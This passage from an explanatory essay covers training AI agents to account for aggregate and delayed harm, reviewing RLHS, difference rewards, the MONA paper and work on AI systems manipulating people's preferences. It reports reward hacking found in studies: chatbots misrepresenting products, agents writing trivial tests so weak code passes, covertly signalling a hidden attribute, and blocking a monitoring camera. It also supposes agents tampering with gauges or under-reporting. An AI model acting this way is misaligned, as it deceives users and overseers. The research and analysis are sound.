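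Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that even if every AI system does what its designers intend, the systems may still cause harm through competition and feedback among themselves and with people. GovSim is a small example, since each agent was pursuing the goal it had been given.

### How far the measurements reach

Trajectory neglect is the best supported of the three claims, mainly because it concerns what safety tests can detect, not how much harm AI will do. Vaid's agents would have looked mostly honest if each had been tested alone. Rating metaphors one at a time could not have revealed that four in five used a river. The colonoscopy trials measured assisted examinations, so they could not have detected a loss of unaided skill, whether or not one exists.

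The measurements support only the first step of the accumulative hypothesis. They show that AI can cause or contribute to some small harms, and they suggest others. None of them shows these harms combining to weaken a society, let alone bringing it close to collapse. They are even further from testing gradual disempowerment, which would require measuring whether governments, employers and cultural institutions respond less to people as these institutions use more AI. Counts of risky conversations don't measure this. Both claims concern changes that would take years, and most of these systems are new, so the lack of data is not evidence that either claim is false.

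The benefits should be counted too. AI tools helped doctors find more adenomas, scientists who used AI wrote more papers, and the short stories got better. Losing a skill can also be harmless. Sharma and colleagues point out that few people are worse off for using GPS instead of navigating by the stars. The loss matters when people still need the skill, for example when the tool fails or when they have to judge whether its answer is right.

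People and institutions may also adapt. Whether small harms accumulate depends on how quickly their effects fade, as in the lake. Few of these studies checked for fading. The Norwegian trial did by taking the AI away, and Vaid did by giving agents a second problem. Both found that the effect could disappear, though the Norwegian doctors may never have lost any skill.

Fan gives a reason not to count on society recovering as it did from earlier technological changes. Those recoveries happened because people learned new skills. If AI interferes with learning, it would slow the recovery as well as add to the harm. Fan proposes testing this by following consenting users over time, measuring what they can do without AI, and varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback.

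## Training an agent to track aggregate and delayed harm

Following people for years would show how AI affects them, but a developer training an agent today needs a score that accounts for those effects before they occur. The developer can show evaluators a simulation of a reply's consequences, reward each agent for its effect on the whole group, judge all copies of a model together, or ask an overseer to estimate each step's long-term value.

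### Rating advice after seeing the result

A shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. A chatbot that falsely recommends one of them may still get a high rating, because the shopper learns the truth only after buying it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, address this by collecting the rating later. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has four steps:

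1. A simulated shopper talks to the chatbot and decides which product to buy, if any.
2. A *world model*, which predicts what happens next, reveals the result, such as whether the television has 8K.
3. An evaluator who knows the results compares two such interactions and picks the better one.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices with standard methods.

The world model must not receive the chatbot's sales talk as input. Its predictions may still be wrong, but the chatbot then can't make them more favorable by making a product sound better than it is.

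Liang and colleagues trained small language models on 10,000 comparisons per task, with a larger model acting as shopper, evaluator and world model. When they trained on ratings given before the result was known, satisfaction rose while the shoppers' true utility fell below zero. Utility was −1 for a product that didn't meet the shopper's requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

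They then gave 200 people a shopping task with one of two trained chatbots. The participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Later rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated results | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

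The first ratings were almost identical, so a score taken at the end of the conversation would have missed a large difference in how well the chatbots served people.

However, the delay in this study lasted only minutes, and one hidden fact about the product determined whether the purchase was a mistake. Liang and colleagues accept that processes with many stages will need more elaborate simulations. The developer also has to know enough about a harm to simulate it.

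The method leaves out aggregate harm because it simulates one shopper at a time. In the lake example, an evaluator could simulate the year twice, with one farm releasing 1 unit today in the first run and 0.8 in the second. If the other 24 farms carry on as before, the lake turns toxic on the same day in both runs.

### Rewarding each agent for its effect on the whole

In the late 1990s David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, studied how to reward many agents that share a goal. Let z be the actions of all the agents, and let G(z) be a score for the group's result, where higher is better. The *difference reward* for agent i is

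D(i) = G(z) − G(z without i)

Agent i's actions don't affect the second term, so the agent can raise its own reward only by raising G. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls a reward with this property *factored* and names this version the "wonderful life utility", after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

If every agent's reward were G itself, the reward would also be factored but hard to learn from. Suppose each of the 25 farms releases either 0 or 1 unit a day at random, and G is minus the total. One farm's choice changes G by 1, while the other 24 farms make it vary by about 2.4 units from day to day. The farm's agent would need roughly 100 days of data to detect its own effect with reasonable confidence, and with 2,500 farms it would need about 10,000 days. The difference reward removes the other farms' releases,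 so the effect is obvious after two days.

In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, agents chose which faulty components to combine so that the errors cancelled out. Agents with this type of reward outperformed conventional methods by more than a factor of ten. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* describes versions of the reward that replace the agent's action with a fixed default or with an average over all its possible actions, instead of removing the agent altogether.

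Difference rewards need not add up to the harm. If damage is the square of the day's total runoff, 25 farms releasing one unit each cause 625 of damage, and 24 cause 576. Each farm's reward is then −49. The 25 rewards total −1,225, almost twice the damage, but each farm still has the right incentive, given what the others do.

The incentive disappears when no single agent can change the outcome. Let G be −1 if the lake turns toxic at any time in the year and 0 otherwise. With 21 farms, each gets −1 − 0 = −1, because the lake would have stayed safe without it. With 25 farms, the lake would have turned toxic without any one of them, so each gets −1 − (−1) = 0, the highest possible score, even though G is at its lowest.

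A finer measure, such as the number of toxic days, restores some of the penalty. But each farm is still scored as if the other 24 would never change. The designer also needs to know what every farm released and to simulate the lake without each farm in turn. Delayed harm counts only if G covers the period in which it occurs.

### Judging every copy at once

If all 25 agents are copies of one model, the designer can compare policies for the whole group. The lake is toxic for 286 days in the year if every copy releases 1 unit a day, but never if every copy releases 0.8. This comparison attributes all 286 toxic days to the policy of releasing 1 unit, even though no single farm's choice changes the outcome.

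Training copies together doesn't guarantee that they will discover this. Suppose each farm's agent decides at random whether to close for the year, and at least five must close to keep the lake safe. If each closes with probability 10%, about one run in ten will show the benefit. If each closes with probability 1%, only about one run in 220,000 will. The designer should therefore have the copies try changes together, because if they all close together in 1% of runs, the benefit will show in at least about one run in a hundred.

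A language model can also reason this way while it works. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, explains that copies of a model make highly correlated choices because they share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Consistent mistakes therefore compound. Because Claude usually can't verify who is asking, Anthropic wants it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response for all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

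Choosing the best policy for a million people mainly handles rare misuse. If the harms from separate replies simply add up, this gives the same answer as minimising the expected harm of one reply. The answers differ when replies interact, as when a million people all receive the same story plot.

The constitution applies the idea to a harm of that sort, the illegitimate seizure of power. Such seizures have traditionally needed many people to cooperate, and Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help. Because every copy of a widely used model could refuse, this could make a difference even where one soldier's refusal might not.

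Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to create synthetic training data. The constitution can therefore influence behaviour without a numerical score for aggregate harm.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has a broader instruction. Under the October 2026 version, models should stay within fixed safety limits and consider the foreseeable effects of their actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This could cover slow harm, but it doesn't settle whether an effect that appears only across a million conversations counts as a consequence of any one of them.

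Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI also moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. That is reasonable for side effects on the user's own files, but less so for side effects on a shared lake. A separate root-level rule requires the model to treat side effects as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a training run, unless explicitly instructed otherwise.

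These documents describe what the companies want, but there is little evidence on how much such reasoning reduces aggregate harm. The best evidence so far comes from GovSim, where prompting agents to reason this way reduced overfishing.

The approach also depends on how many contributors are copies of the same agent. If five developers each run five farms, each developer's policy is pivotal, because closing any five farms saves the lake. If 25 developers each run one farm, judging a developer's copies together is the same as judging one agent, and every score can again be zero.

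Sometimes the best plan requires copies of an agent to behave differently. If farms can reduce their runoff only by closing, the best plan is for exactly five to close. Copies in identical situations can't choose which five unless something distinguishes them, such as a number for each farm. The designer also needs to know how many copies are running, which an agent inside a single conversation usually can't find out.

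### An overseer who looks ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, put the forecast in the overseer's score and have the agent optimise only its current step. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At step i, an agent trained this way chooses the action that maximises

r_I(s(i), a(i)) + r_A(s(i), a(i))

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. An ordinary agent also adds the rewards it expects to earn at every later step.

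Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high score through a combination of steps that its designers would not want. If an ordinary agent can earn more later by disabling a sensor now, training reinforces disabling it. Under MONA, later rewards never affect the score for that step, so the agent disables the sensor only if doing so looks good immediately. They proved that the agent has an incentive to control its current state and reward, but not later ones.

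They tested MONA in three simple settings:

- **Writing tests.** A language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. Its reward depended on whether the tests were correct and on how many the program passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by bad programs that passed them. With MONA it earned less reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.
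- **Judging loans.** A model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's didn't change.
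- **Blocking a camera.** An agent on a grid earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera saw the box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then scored with both. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

The same approach can penalize delayed harm. If each unit of pollutant does $34 of future damage, an overseer can subtract $34 from the agent's reward for each unit on the day it is released, and the agent doesn't have to experience the damage. The approach can also cover aggregate harm if the overseer knows what the other farms are doing.

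The agent will then be only as careful as the overseer's forecasts make it. The forecasts don't have to be perfect. In the camera test, agents coped with very inaccurate ones if they could plan a little further ahead, though planning too far brought the hacking back. But an overseer who doesn't know about the toxic threshold will approve every release. MONA removes the incentive for an agent to plot over many steps, but the farms cause damage without plotting.

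MONA also sacrifices good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. They thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intended it for much more capable ones.

### Steering people instead of helping them

MONA gives up a lot to keep distant outcomes out of the agent's reward, because an agent rewarded for those outcomes can often improve its score by changing whatever produces the score. An agent rewarded for a low pollution reading next year gains by moving the gauge to cleaner water. If its reward counts the other farms' runoff, it gains by sabotaging their pumps. If it is rewarded for the residents' satisfaction, it may find it easier to persuade them that cloudy water is natural than to filter it.

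Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analysed that last possibility. They add the person's state of mind, θ(t), to the usual model. It includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change it. If the person judges each step as it happens, the agent maximises

R_θ(0)(step 0) + R_θ(1)(step 1) + R_θ(2)(step 2) + …

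where R_θ(t) is how someone in state θ(t) scores a step. The agent can therefore raise the total by giving people what they want or by changing what they want.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each later exposure at +100. Exposing him is a bad plan over one step but the best plan over three or more. They prove more generally that, in a broad class of cases with two possible states of mind, an agent that plans far enough ahead will permanently change a person's mind if doing so leads to a higher average score than leaving it alone.

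Shortening the agent's horizon doesn't always help. Clickbait gets a click now but erodes trust later, so only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it. An agent that learns from distant outcomes to avoid delayed harm therefore needs a long horizon. The danger is that a long horizon also makes it possible and worthwhile for the agent to influence people in more ways.

Another option is to choose whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possibilities, and all had flaws:

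- Judging everything by the person's final preferences gives the agent almost complete freedom to manipulate them along the way.
- Judging by the initial preferences can stop people from ever changing their minds. It can also make them miserable. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so an assistant loyal to that ambition pushes him into a life he then hates.
- Requiring that every state of mind the person could reach prefers the policy to doing nothing rules out harmful persuasion. It is often so strict that doing nothing is the only policy left.

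They conclude that there may be no single correct objective, though people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

MONA avoids some of this because the agent gets no credit for what Bob will think tomorrow, but it still gets credit for its overseer's immediate approval. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to make a bad action look good when the overseer judges it, and that MONA can't stop a model from flattering its user in a single reply.

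RLHS is meant to remove that incentive by showing evaluators how things turned out. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can make hacking over several steps possible again. They tested a version of the loan task in which approval for each summary depended on the decision a frozen decision-maker made after reading it. The agent soon learned to convey nationality to the decision-maker through tone. A chatbot trained with RLHS could similarly learn which phrases sway the simulated shopper. That is harmless if the simulated result captures everything that matters to the shopper, but the chatbot could exploit anything the simulation gets wrong.

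Simulated hindsight is the better choice for harms with a short, well-understood chain of consequences, such as buying the wrong television, because the evaluator mainly lacks information. Approval in advance is safer for long tasks in which the agent can affect its own evaluation. Both methods need someone to model the harm correctly.

### Keeping the account outside the agent

One objection is that the agent shouldn't track total harm to society. An agent in one conversation can't see the million others, and one that believes it is protecting the whole world may override the people it works for. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes from the new Model Spec, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. OpenAI had already explained in March 2026 that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously.

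Developers can see much more than one agent can. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that looks for patterns across conversations without showing staff the individual transcripts. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system then groups similar summaries and hides groups too small to be anonymous. In one case, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search results, a pattern that broke the rules even though no single conversation did.

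A per-conversation score lacks this kind of evidence, but the evidence has gaps too. A developer sees only its own service, and usually only what people type. It can't see whether they regretted a decision a year later, or what happens with models that people run on their own computers. Following each user for years would fill some of those gaps but considerably reduce users' privacy.

Regulators can ask companies to look beyond the effects of individual actions. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services every year. In July 2025, the EU also published a voluntary code of practice to help AI model developers comply with its AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models must identify systemic risks and should consider, among other features, whether a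 risk grows with the number of users, can compound or cascade into others, or is hard to reverse.

The code therefore gives developers a reason to look for accumulating harm but no method for measuring it. Every signatory must assess four specific risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For most slow harms, the developer must first decide that the risk is systemic. The list of features also includes high velocity, which makes a sudden danger easier to recognise as systemic than one that builds up over a decade.

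The objection is right about who should track the total harm. But if nobody tells the agents about that total, it won't affect what they do until a developer retrains or restricts them. The agents only need to know how much their next action would add to it.

### A signal for the lake farms

A water authority could keep the account for the lake and send each agent a daily price. As in the Clean Water Act example, the authority wants the stock to settle at 900 units, which allows 18 units of runoff a day. Suppose a farm that produces q units of untreated runoff a day earns 10q − 5q² dollars. Without a charge, it earns the most at q = 1. Each agent's score for the day is

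10q − 5q² − pq

where p is the price per unit. An agent that maximises this chooses q = 1 − p/10. At $2.80 it chooses 0.72, and the 25 farms together produce 18 units. Each farm's daily earnings before the charge fall by about 39 cents, from $5 to $4.61.

In this design, the authority finds the price by simulating the lake for several years, as in RLHS, with all 25 copies responding to the price at once. Every farm therefore pays for its runoff, even when no single farm's runoff changes the outcome. As in MONA, training credits the agent only for the current day's score, so it doesn't reward the agent for tampering with a gauge or misleading an official to raise later scores. The charge applies when a farm produces runoff, so the farm can't avoid it by storing the runoff in ponds.

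The authority should also compare the lake's actual stock with its forecast. Suppose the stock has settled at 900 when three farms outside the scheme open and each release 1 unit a day. Total runoff rises to 21 units a day, enough to turn the lake toxic on the 55th day after they open. If the authority notices in time, it can raise the price to $4. The 25 agents then cut back to 0.6 units each without needing to know why the price changed, and the total returns to 18.

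Several harms remain unscored. An agent could under-report today's runoff. MONA doesn't prevent this because it takes only one step, so the authority needs meters that the agents can't alter. The developer could also bring back the incentive to manipulate the price by training several versions of the agent and keeping whichever earns the most over a year. This may select a version that distorts the gauge, even though training never rewarded that version for doing so.

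The price also covers only what the authority knows about. If the lake actually turns toxic at 850 units, it will do so on day 144 even if every farm has paid in full. Farms pay nothing to release a second pollutant that nobody measures. The price also won't cover the harm if farmers come to rely on their agents and forget how to manage runoff themselves, or if the agents' advice gradually persuades them to vote for a higher ceiling.
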